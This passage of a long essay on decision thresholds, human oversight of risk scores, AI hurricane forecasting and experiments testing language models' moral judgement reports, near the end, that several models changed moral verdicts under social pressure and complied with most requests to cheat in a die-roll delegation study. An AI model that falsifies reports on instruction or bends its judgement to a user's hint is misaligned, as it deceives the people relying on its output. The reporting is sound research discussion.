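None of the bail or Colorado studies included real cases decided by a score alone, so they can't show directly how much the people contributed. The Swedish mammography trial has the same limitation.

Grimon and Mills tried to estimate the result of investigating only the 30% of children with the highest risk scores. Where this rule matched the workers' decision, the researchers used the actual outcome. For children whom workers had investigated but whose scores were below the top 30%, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the rule. For children in the top 30% whom workers had not investigated, they tried a range of guesses about how much an investigation helps.

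Even with these generous assumptions, the score alone did no better than workers who could see it. The workers did slightly better under realistic guesses, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills describe people and the algorithm as complementary. Their data clearly support the claim that workers did better with the score than without it, but only weakly support the claim that workers with the score did better than the score alone.

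The score was also poorly suited to use on its own because it ignored the current allegation. A child with no history and a clear report of sexual abuse could get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. An AI system that could read the report would be a much stronger alternative than the score, and these trials provide very little evidence of how it would compare with the workers.

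### Measuring the people who override

Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight will suit every agency, because the effect of oversight depends on who does it. An agency that lets all of its officials override risk scores, or none of them, will treat its best and worst officials alike.

A court can't easily identify the best judges from their CVs. In the bail study, neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted whether a judge was skilled. Only a background in law enforcement did, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group. That is a reason to check former officers' decisions carefully, but a court can't infer much from it about any particular judge.

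A judge's past performance is a better guide to her later performance. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If a judge's earlier record suggested a misconduct rate one percentage point above the algorithm's, her later rate was on average 0.69 points above it, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

Measuring one judge's performance still takes many cases. The average judge in the study released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16%, the standard error from chance alone is about 1.6 points, so a judge exactly as good as the algorithm could easily look two or three points worse. By the formula used earlier for comparing forecasters, confirming a true gap of 2.4 points would take about 1,800 released defendants, or about twelve years of work at the average judge's pace. Angelova and colleagues therefore trust their estimate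 of the share of judges who did badly much more than their estimate for any one judge.

An agency can learn faster by pooling overrides that people make for the same reason. If judges had to record why they departed from the algorithm, the court could look at every case in which a judge cited a missing telephone number and check whether those defendants misbehaved more. It would also need to account for the missing outcomes, for example by using cases in which other judges released similar defendants. The court could then add the useful reasons to the algorithm and tell judges to ignore the rest.

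A fair comparison also depends on how cases are shared out. If the most experienced judge gets all the hardest cases, her record will look worse than it should, and a rota like the city's avoids this. Overrides would be easier to evaluate in the emergency manager's county, which can check every change she makes to the forecast because an evacuation doesn't hide whether the district flooded.

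## Separating the probability from the value judgement

When a bail judge overrides a risk score, she may disagree with the prediction or about how much risk to accept. An emergency manager can separate the two judgements by recording the chance of a flood separately from how bad each outcome would be. People who think that forecasts themselves need moral judgement doubt that this separation is possible, and philosophers have argued about it since the 1950s.

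### Inductive risk and Jeffrey's reply

Their main argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but would accept less certainty that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

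If he was right, an AI that tells the manager "the district won't flood" has made a moral judgement, because it has treated some chance of people drowning as small enough to ignore.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a test makes it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough to vaccinate a pet monkey but too low to vaccinate a child. A scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe will give either the vet or the doctor the wrong answer. Jeffrey's solution was to give both of them the probability and let each decide. In the same way, a 4% chance of flooding might be enough to close a campsite but not to move intensive-care patients, some of whom could die during the move.

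Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability of 4% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 4%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey denied that scientists have to accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

If a forecaster's evidence supports a 4% chance of a flood and she reports 7% to be safe, her expected Brier score worsens by (0.07 − 0.04)² = 0.0009. Reporting 1% would worsen it by the same amount. Scoring therefore gives her a practical reason to report 4% to both the hospital and the campsite, however much harm a flood would do to each. The stakes should still affect how long she spends on research, since another hour of checking is worth more when lives depend on the answer.

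Philosophers still disagree about whether Rudner or Jeffrey was right. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen (2021) argues that Rudner's defenders have failed to refute Jeffrey. In *Individual values and inductive risk*, Hatchwell uses theories of rational belief to defend Jeffrey's reply.

### Values that enter before the probability

The strongest challenge to Jeffrey comes from the choices a forecaster makes before reporting a probability. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical of whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists have examined the study's slides of female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists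 could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they decided by majority vote.

Pathologists have to classify the borderline slides. Calling them all benign risks weak regulation and more illness, while calling them all malignant risks needless regulation that costs industry money. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally keep these concerns from affecting the classifications, but the livers of the rats on higher doses showed other damage that a pathologist would recognise. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to weigh the consequences of error. Her case shows that values could have affected the counts, but not that they did, because the standard categories for rat tumours had also changed by 1990.

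Flood records can have the same problem. Suppose a county has records of 200 similar storms. Water entered homes in 8 of them, and in another 6 it reached the doorsteps or the gauge failed at the peak. A forecaster who counts only the 8 clear cases gets 4%, and one who also counts the 6 unclear cases gets 7%. They could give the manager different numbers even if they agreed completely about the weather.

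Jeffrey's approach can also be applied one step earlier, when the storms are classified. The forecaster could report both figures, or estimate the probability that each doubtful storm counts as a flood. This works for six storms, but nobody could do it for every doubtful record in the data behind a large AI model. It is usually better to define the event by the harm that the decision is about. If the manager is worried about people drowning at home, water on the doorstep doesn't count as a flood.

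Choosing the question is also a judgement about what matters. The Colorado child-protection score predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home, which is a measurable proxy for harm. Designers often choose a proxy because the data exist. The manager can easily score a question about the harbour gauge, but the answer may be of little use for a mobile-home park two miles upriver. If nobody asks about the park, its residents have no forecast, even if the model is accurate.

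Value judgements are built more deeply into a model that gives only a yes or no. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, explains that the model's builders have to decide how bad each kind of error is, because training minimises the total error, weighted by severity. The data can't supply those weights. A model built on the assumption that a missed flood is 19 times as bad as a needless evacuation will recommend evacuating when the probability of a flood is above about 5%, while one that treats the errors as equally bad will recommend it only above 50%. Karaca's argument is much weaker for a model that reports a probability, which is a good reason to ask for one.

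Even the choice of score favours some users over others. Reporting 7% when the correct probability is 4% adds 0.0009 to the expected Brier score. Reporting 70% when it is 40% adds 0.09, a hundred times as much. But if the county evacuates above 5%, only the small error changes the decision. A model with an excellent overall score could still be unreliable in the range the manager needs, so she should check that range separately.

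Forecasting therefore depends on moral judgement to choose the question, define the outcome, decide how to treat doubtful records and set the form of the answer. People can make all of these choices long before a storm. Estimating the probability then takes no further moral judgement, so the argument from inductive risk is not a reason for a person to approve each forecast on the night of the storm.

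### The evacuation threshold

Suppose evacuating the district costs $3 million in transport, shelters and lost wages. If it floods with everyone at home, the county counts the harm as $60 million, made up of $20 million for injuries and rescues and four deaths at $10 million each. Damage to houses isn't included, because they flood whether or not anyone is inside. If evacuating would prevent all of the $60 million, the manager should order people out when

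chance of flooding × $60 million > $3 million,

which means whenever the chance is above 3/60, or 5%. This is her decision threshold, the probability above which she acts.

An AI forecaster puts the chance at 4%, and the manager puts it at 7%. On the AI's forecast, the expected harm of staying is 0.04 × $60 million = $2.4 million, which is less than the cost of leaving. On the manager's forecast, the expected harm is $4.2 million, which is more, so people should leave. To agree on what to do, the two seem to need to debate the weather forecast.

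Now suppose the county council decides to count each death as $20 million. The harm of a flood rises to $100 million and the threshold falls to 3%. Both forecasts are above it, so the manager should evacuate whichever she believes. The choice between the 4% and 7% forecasts matters only if the harm is between about $43 million and $75 million. Under either forecast, she should stay if the harm is below that range and evacuate if it is above.

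The county may never find out which forecast was better, because it would need about 400 similar storms to have a good chance of telling a true frequency of 4% from one of 7%. The council can decide in an evening how to weigh a death, and that decision may remove the need to choose between the forecasters.

If some people refuse to go and evacuating would therefore prevent only 80% of the harm, the threshold rises from 5% to 3/48, or 6.25%. The calculation also assumes that the manager's 7% is her honest estimate, without the extra caution that the retailer's planners added to theirs.

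### Who pays for false alarms

If the county evacuates every time the chance is 7%, it will evacuate about 14 times for each flood, and 13 of them will be needless. The $3 million figure doesn't show who bears the cost. Suppose $1.8 million of it is wages lost by 1,500 workers without paid leave, or $1,200 each. After 14 evacuations, each of them has lost nearly $17,000, while neighbours who can work from a hotel have lost very little.

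The council might decide that a dollar lost by these workers should count double. Evacuating would then cost 1.2 + (2 × 1.8) = $4.8 million, which changes the thresholds again:

| Harm of a flood | Lost wages counted once | Lost wages counted double |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 5%: the forecasts disagree | 8%: both say stay |
| $100 million | 3%: both say evacuate | 4.8%: the forecasts disagree |

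The same two forecasts can lead to an evacuation, no evacuation or a dispute, depending on two value judgements that no weather model can make.

The workers may not want a higher threshold, since they could also be the people most likely to drown. The county could instead pay them for the days they lose. An evacuation would still cost $3 million, but taxpayers would share that cost, and the council would have less reason to count the lost wages double. The council would be unlikely to think of this solution from the 5% threshold alone, so it needs to see how the costs are distributed as well as the total.

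### Hurricane forecasts and warnings

US hurricane forecasting already divides the work roughly this way. The National Hurricane Center issues forecasts and warnings, and state and local officials decide whether to order evacuations. AI has changed the forecasting very quickly.

Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who has advised the NHC, reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks more accurately than the NHC's official forecasts in 2026, up to 6 September. Its advantage was as much as 30% at five days, but it only matched the official forecasts on storm intensity. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a tool that blends several models and corrects their biases. In 2025, DeepMind's model ranked first for Atlantic storm tracks and the official forecast second, according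 to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

The human forecasters in these results could see the AI's forecasts. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the NHC has used AI models since June 2025 and in 2026 added DeepMind's to some of the blends its forecasters consult. On tracks, the forecasters still did worse than the AI alone, as people with AI help usually did in experiments where the AI was more accurate than people working without it.

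The choice of AI model also matters. Lowry called the intensity forecasts of the European weather centre's AI model "absolutely atrocious" because they were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. The model's developers have since introduced a correction.

Before Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October, DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would reach the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first sent it towards south-eastern Louisiana, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). But the NHC's blended forecast was better on the storm's strength. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, explains that AI models need detailed data to learn how storms strengthen, but direct observations are sparse over the open ocean. In September, Hurricane Polo grew from a tropical storm to Category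 5 in 24 hours. When forecasters miss a change like that near land, people may not have time to leave.

Better forecasts give a manager more time. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, DeepMind's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. A county that needs three days to evacuate its coast can now decide using a forecast about as accurate as the one it used to get a day later.

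The model also runs 1,000 scenarios for each storm, up from 50 in 2025, which is a large improvement for a threshold of 5%. If the model's true probability for an outcome is 4%, the outcome will occur in about 2 of 50 runs, and the estimate will have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points from sampling error alone. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is 0.6 points. The extra runs let the manager tell 4% from 7%, but they can't correct a model that is wrong about the storm.

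NHC officials describe several jobs that people still do. Dan Brown, its operations chief, told AFP that an algorithm does not examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, and that specialists decide which models to trust when some "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Its director, Michael Brennan, told NPR that forecasters turn a storm forecast into the hazards people need to prepare for. In WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026), Wallace Hogsett, a science officer at the NHC's parent agency, says people also test new tools and give the public a coherent message. These claims are plausible, but all three men work for the government's forecasting service, and none of them quantifies how much each job adds.

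Most of this is forecasting and communication, but the preference for shifting a predicted track gradually is a value judgement. Forecasters do this even when the models' predictions jump, because evacuations are hard to start and stop. Lowry writes that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track had smaller errors than the official one but jumped around, while the NHC moved its track steadily east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the NHC had settled on the right track sooner.

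If a model's jumps usually reverse, averaging its recent runs makes the forecast more accurate. Smoothing beyond that point mixes the best estimate with a judgement about what people can cope with, which is what Jeffrey wanted to avoid. A county could instead put the caution in its own rule, for example by evacuating only after two forecasts in a row above 5% and calling people back only when the chance falls below 2%. This wouldn't help residents who watch the track on television and stop believing it after the third jump. The NHC therefore has a good case for smoothing the public track, as long as emergency managers can also see the unsmoothed probabilities.

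### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast does not change a hurricane's path. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms* that predictions about people are different, because they tend to push events towards the predicted outcome. In a podcast interview, *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), she gives the example of a hiring algorithm that rates an applicant as unemployable. Other employers use much the same algorithm or data, so they reject him too. He stays out of work, and the company that sold the algorithm can count its prediction as correct.

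Suppose the algorithm rejects 100 applicants, 60 of whom would have done the job well. If no employer hires any of them, the records don't show the 60 mistakes. An employer who hired ten of the rejected applicants at random would probably find that about six were good. Without a test like this, a high accuracy figure for predictions that decide people's chances means very little.

Véliz goes further and argues that predictions about people become more accurate only because someone is determining what they will do. This is too strong, because the manager can predict that most evacuated families will want to go home within a week without making them want it. But control is one way to make a forecast come true. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford (2026) shares some of her unease about accurate forecasts from systems that the world's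 most powerful companies control. A buyer can reasonably ask whether the seller of a forecast also gains from the outcome.

Flood forecasts can also affect events when they predict harm to people as well as water levels. A forecast of four deaths is self-defeating if it leads the manager to evacuate and nobody dies. Someone who scored it against the death toll would wrongly conclude that the model overestimates deaths. The forecast should have estimated how many people would die if they stayed.

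Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose petrol stations have a 20% chance of running dry before the storm, and publishing a forecast makes people fill their tanks, which raises the chance by half the published figure. If the county publishes 20%, the chance becomes 30%, so the forecast is too low. If it publishes 40%, the chance becomes 20 + 20 = 40%. A forecaster who publishes 40% in every such case will be perfectly calibrated but will have doubled the risk of a shortage.

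Jeffrey's reply fails in this case because the forecaster has no single probability to report until somebody decides what to publish. For *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 forecasting experts about the harm forecasts can do. They argue that judging such harm can require comparing what would happen with and without publication, and considering how far forecasters could have foreseen people's reactions. The forecaster can give a separate probability for each option, such as saying nothing, publishing a figure, or announcing that tankers are on the way, and an official should then choose among the options.

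### Setting the threshold, and finding one that a machine has set

The people who set the threshold should have the standing to weigh one resident's drowning against another's lost wages. In a county, the elected council has that standing and a software company does not. The council should set the threshold after hearing from the emergency manager and the people who would have to leave. Whether an AI could choose the threshold well is a separate question, which researchers can test.

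The council should set the threshold before the storm season, when nobody yet knows which district is in danger, and review it every year. Harford says that forecasting exercises bring experts and decision-makers together to think in a structured way, and that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A county that buys its forecasts from an AI loses some of these benefits, but could recover part of them by debating the threshold properly.

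The written record should have two parts. The council approves the standing part, which defines the event, lists the harms counted and who bears them, and gives the threshold and the calculation behind it. This part should also specify who may depart from the threshold and for what kind of reason. During each storm, the manager adds the second part, which records the forecast exactly as she received it, any new information, her decision, and her reason if she departed from the threshold. If people die in a flood after a 4% forecast, an inquiry can then tell whether the forecast was poor, the threshold was too high, or the manager ignored both, before anyone discusses blame.

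Rudner wanted scientists to be explicit about the value decisions in their work for much the same reason. He warned that people who ignore these decisions still make them, but "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

Software makes it easy to mix the probability with a value judgement by accident. Magnus (2021) notes in *The scope of inductive risk* that when people follow a convention or rely on an opaque algorithm, the values in the result may belong to an institution or to someone who made the choice long ago. A manager should suspect a hidden threshold whenever a system gives her a colour, a word such as "high" or a recommendation without a probability. She can ask the supplier at what probability the output changes. If the supplier can't say, she can run the system on a range of past storms, from harmless to severe, and see where the output changes.

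If a system switches to recommending evacuation when the probability of a flood reaches t, the threshold implies that a missed flood is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless evacuation. A threshold of 50%, a common default, makes the two equally bad, which few councillors would vote for if they saw it written down. At 20% a missed flood is 4 times as bad, and at 5% it is 19 times as bad.

Some thresholds are harder to spot. A system that sends only its ten most urgent alerts a day has a threshold that depends on how busy the day is, so the same street might get a warning on a quiet day but none during the worst storm of the year. A software update can also change the threshold without anyone deciding to change it. If a score of 7 used to mean a 5% chance and means 9% in the new version, a county that still evacuates at 7 has nearly doubled the risk it accepts.

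Asking a language model "Should we evacuate?" has a similar effect, since any answer requires a view of what the outcomes are worth. The manager should ask it for the chance of flooding and compare that with the council's threshold herself. If she also wants its recommendation, she should give it the threshold and check that the recommendation agrees with her comparison.

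## Testing the moral judgement of AI models

A model can estimate the chance of a flood without moral judgement, and the manager can apply the council's threshold to decide whether to evacuate. But a rule can't cover every case. Suppose the county has two buses left on the evening of the storm, enough to evacuate either a nursing home or a mobile-home park. The park is more likely to flood, but its residents can more easily leave on foot. If the manager lets a model allocate the buses, she delegates a moral decision. Researchers have begun to test whether models lack the moral judgement for this, as many people assume.

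### What a delegated decision needs

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable verdicts, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for appropriate reasons. Sending the buses where most thoughtful people would send them is moral performance. Moral competence also requires the model to base that decision on relevant considerations, such as who could leave without help, and ignore irrelevant ones, such as which site the manager mentioned first. Some people reserve "competence" for agents who also have motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A model that was competent in this sense would care what happens to the residents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models are not competent in this sense.

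The county can't test a model on every case it will face, so acceptable verdicts in the tested cases aren't enough. The county also needs a reason to expect good verdicts in untested cases, and evidence that the model reasons from the right considerations provides that reason. A model that takes account of who can leave without help will probably also handle a choice between a school and a campsite.

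Caring matters less directly, by leading people to do things nobody asked for, such as phoning the nursing home to check that the bus arrived, or refusing a bad order. But the county can test whether a model does these things without settling whether it cares. Whether good moral judgement would be enough to justify delegating the decision is a separate question.

### Why testing moral competence is hard

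In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which *Nature* published in February, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests measure performance but don't establish competence. They describe three problems.

One problem, which Haas and her co-authors call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning from its training data without responding to the reasons in the case. Many texts recommend rescuing the frail first, so a model could send the buses to the nursing home by repeating them, and would do the same if the nursing home stood safely on a hill. They want to test for imitation with new questions that no model has seen. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university.

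Another problem is moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations interact and the same detail can matter in one case but not in another. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A good test therefore varies both relevant and irrelevant details and checks that only the relevant ones affect the model's verdict.

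The last problem is that reasonable people and cultures disagree about morality, so a tester often has no agreed answer to compare a model's with. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models' judgements matched people's on dilemmas where people agreed with each other. Where people were divided, the models relied on a narrower set of values than people did. If residents were split over the buses, a model might leave out some of the minority's reasons, which the council would want to hear.

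Models also need to be able to work out what their values require in practice. *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that most tests look at what models value and neglect this ability. Without it, a model could give proper weight to disabled residents and still send them a bus with steps that some of them can't climb.

Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter that he doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, though future ones might. He also said that nobody yet has the tests to establish it. If he is right, the evidence can't show that models lack moral competence either, so people who rely on that claim need more than the absence of proof that models have it.

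### Rewording the dilemma

One large test of consistency uses posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 2,939 posts in 11 ways while preserving the central conflict. Four other models made 129,156 judgements of these versions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the models' instructions on a smaller sample.

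| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs on the same post) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added cue, such as "everyone says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| The order: explanation first, then verdict | 22.8% |
| The position of the same instructions in the prompt | 22.5% |
| Free-form advice in place of a fixed set of verdicts | 55.0% |

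Trivial edits affected verdicts no more than running the same post again. Changes in point of view had a much larger effect. Retelling the posts in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. But rewriting them as ordinary first-person dilemmas, without the forum's own language, changed 21.3%, even though the originals were already in the first person. The label "point of view" is therefore slightly misleading, since most of the effect seems to come from removing the signs that these were forum posts.

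In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was wrong, three blamed him. Some human readers might react the same way, since the new ending makes him sound less willing to listen. Verdicts were generally least stable in cases like this, where no one was clearly at fault.

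The effect of the instructions is more worrying for the county, because moving them adds no information about the case. But the 55% is probably too high, because another model had to sort the free-form advice into verdicts, and two people who checked a difficult sample agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

All four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were already old when the study appeared in March 2026. In May, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer models on 100 scenarios, with and without extra time to reason. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of the ten reworded pairs. This is encouraging, but with only ten pairs, a model that changed its verdict on one rewording in five would still do that well 38% of the time.

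The share of verdicts that changed with reasoning ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to 9% for Qwen3.5. Claude used an average of only 33 tokens, or word fragments, of reasoning per question, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so its low rate does not show that its first answers would stay the same after long deliberation.

The five models all agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios before reasoning. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed, and this average rose to 6.7 with reasoning. Philosophers have long disagreed about many of these cases, so the models weren't necessarily making mistakes. But a county that leaves its hardest cases to a model may get a different answer depending on which supplier it chose.

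### Distractions and social pressure

Real requests for help also contain details that are irrelevant to the decision. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories, such as an account of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. Even on questions with obvious answers, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made the small model Llama 3.2 3B less likely to choose the moral action, by more than 30 percentage points on average.

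That figure overstates the effect of mood. Pleasant and neutral stories also made Llama's choices worse, so much of the decline seems to have come from the extra text. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most slightly more than 10 points. GPT-4.1, the largest model in the study, changed much less, and the stories had mostly insignificant effects on how it judged other people's behaviour.

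Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how nine models respond to social pressure by telling them that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models were more likely to change their answer when such a hint was right. On moral questions, they followed right and wrong hints equally often, about 37% of the time. However, their original answers matched the benchmark's moral labels only 50.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If their answers were almost unrelated to the labels, it is not surprising that the models couldn't tell a "right" hint from a "wrong" one.

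GPT-4o changed its moral answers only about 14% of the time, compared with about 65% for GPT-4o-mini. Still, a manager who wants a model's view of where to send the buses should ask for it before telling the model which site she favours.

### Picking out what matters

Most tests of moral judgement give the model a tidy description in which nearly every detail matters. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence and found only one that required models to identify the moral issues in a raw stream of information. Only three tested whether models could recognise that they needed more information.

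Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to fill both gaps. They asked members of the public and six models to identify which features of a case mattered, explain how much and why, reach a conclusion, and name any further information they would want. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them.

On 12 published dilemmas, every model did at least as well as the public on all five tasks. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases with irrelevant details and less morally loaded language, and three of the six models did worse than the public at identifying what mattered in them. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet implies that raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

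The human answers had an advantage because the researchers picked the best of several for each case. An official writing during a storm may not reach that standard. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than people at identifying missing information, even on the new cases, but the researchers had explicitly prompted it to do so. A manager who asks only where to send the buses needs a model that identifies missing information without being prompted.

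These models are now old as well, and two papers from 2026 are more optimistic. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a benchmark on which leading models had satisfied only 60–75% of the items on philosophers' checklists. When they asked models to write their own checklists, those from three leading models covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' items were more specific than the benchmark's rules allowed. After they rewrote these items, the average score rose from 71% to 89%.

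Longer checklists naturally cover more, and the models' lists contained many points that the philosophers' did not. Small models did nearly as well as large ones. Llama 3.2 3B, the model whose choices got so much worse after an irrelevant story, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, so listing the right considerations evidently doesn't guarantee acting on them.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested noisy cases again, with eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without noise (emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat). Software scored how similar the lists were in meaning. Lists for unrelated cases scored about 0.61 on average, while lists for clean and noisy versions of the same case scored between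 0.80 and 0.86. The noise often changed the number of features a model listed, but apparently not their subject matter.

The newer models may well be better at this, but the two studies by Kilov's group can't measure the improvement, because the earlier one compared models with people and the later one compared each model with itself. A model that answered every case with the same vague list about harm and fairness would get a perfect score in the later study.

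In October, Google DeepMind researchers De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) showed in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that a model can become more consistent without its judgement improving. They trained a small model to argue well about dilemmas from classic novels. After training, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's one-sided framing slightly more often. A county that tested only whether the order of the buses' destinations changed the model's verdict would have concluded that the training had worked.

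None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, so the failures of older models are weak evidence that a current model would fail, but nobody has shown that it wouldn't.

### Comparing the model with the official on duty

People often like the moral advice that models give. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

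These ratings measure how good the advice seemed. An earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2024), found that people rated GPT-4's answers to moral questions above those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that writing style caused the higher ratings. Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models in the 2025 study by Kilov's group lost much of their advantage when the cases became messier, although they presumably wrote just as well. But a model's fluent justification could still persuade a council to send the buses to the wrong place.

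If the county doesn't use a model, an official decides, and that person's moral judgement isn't perfectly stable either. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so, though critics dispute how sound this research is. The bail judges offer better evidence, since the less skilled ones became stricter in unrelated cases after a released defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

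Evidence that a model's verdicts change for bad reasons therefore supports keeping the official only if the model's verdicts change for such reasons more often than the official's, or in more harmful ways. This is possible, because Kim and Flanigan cite a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues that found stronger versions of some human moral biases in models. One was omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by doing nothing. A model with that bias might be too willing to leave people in a flood zone.

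A model's quirks can also do more damage than an official's. An official's bad mood affects one county for one evening, whereas every county that uses the same model may repeat its mistake. However, a county can test a model on a thousand cases overnight to find its quirks, which no official would agree to.

### Delegation and dishonesty

People may behave differently when a machine carries out their instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results, paying them one cent for each point reported. Someone who always reported a six could expect to earn about 25 cents more than someone who reported honestly.

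When people reported die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and about 75% of those who wrote an explicit rule for each roll asked for honest reports. The honest share was about 50% among those who chose example data to train the machine, and about 15% among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Köbis and his co-authors think that vague instructions make cheating more comfortable, because people never have to say what they want the machine to do.

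The sums were tiny and the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, so the 15% doesn't mean that most officials would lie about a flood. But a similar temptation exists in government. A manager might never tell a model to understate the danger to the park, yet willingly tell it to "keep evacuation costs down". Keeping a person in the loop doesn't protect against dishonesty that starts with that person. Explicit rules that other people can read are safer than a general goal.

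The researchers also compared how people and machines respond to dishonest requests. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary English, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked people. About half of the people asked to cheat refused completely, although they would have earned more by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with the large majority of these requests. Warnings that specifically prohibited cheating on the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

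This is one of the better arguments for having people carry out decisions, since a clerk who refuses to falsify a record can stop a dishonest manager. Its strength depends on how often clerks refuse when their jobs are at risk and whether current models still comply with such orders. All four models in the experiment are old, and the county can easily test a new one.

### A test for the county's own cases

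A decider can borrow the best parts of these experiments. For the buses, the test could go like this:

1. **Write the cases.** Describe choices from past storms and exercises as they would really arrive, with the irrelevant details left in. Run each several times, using the exact instructions that the county plans to use, to see how often the answer changes by itself.
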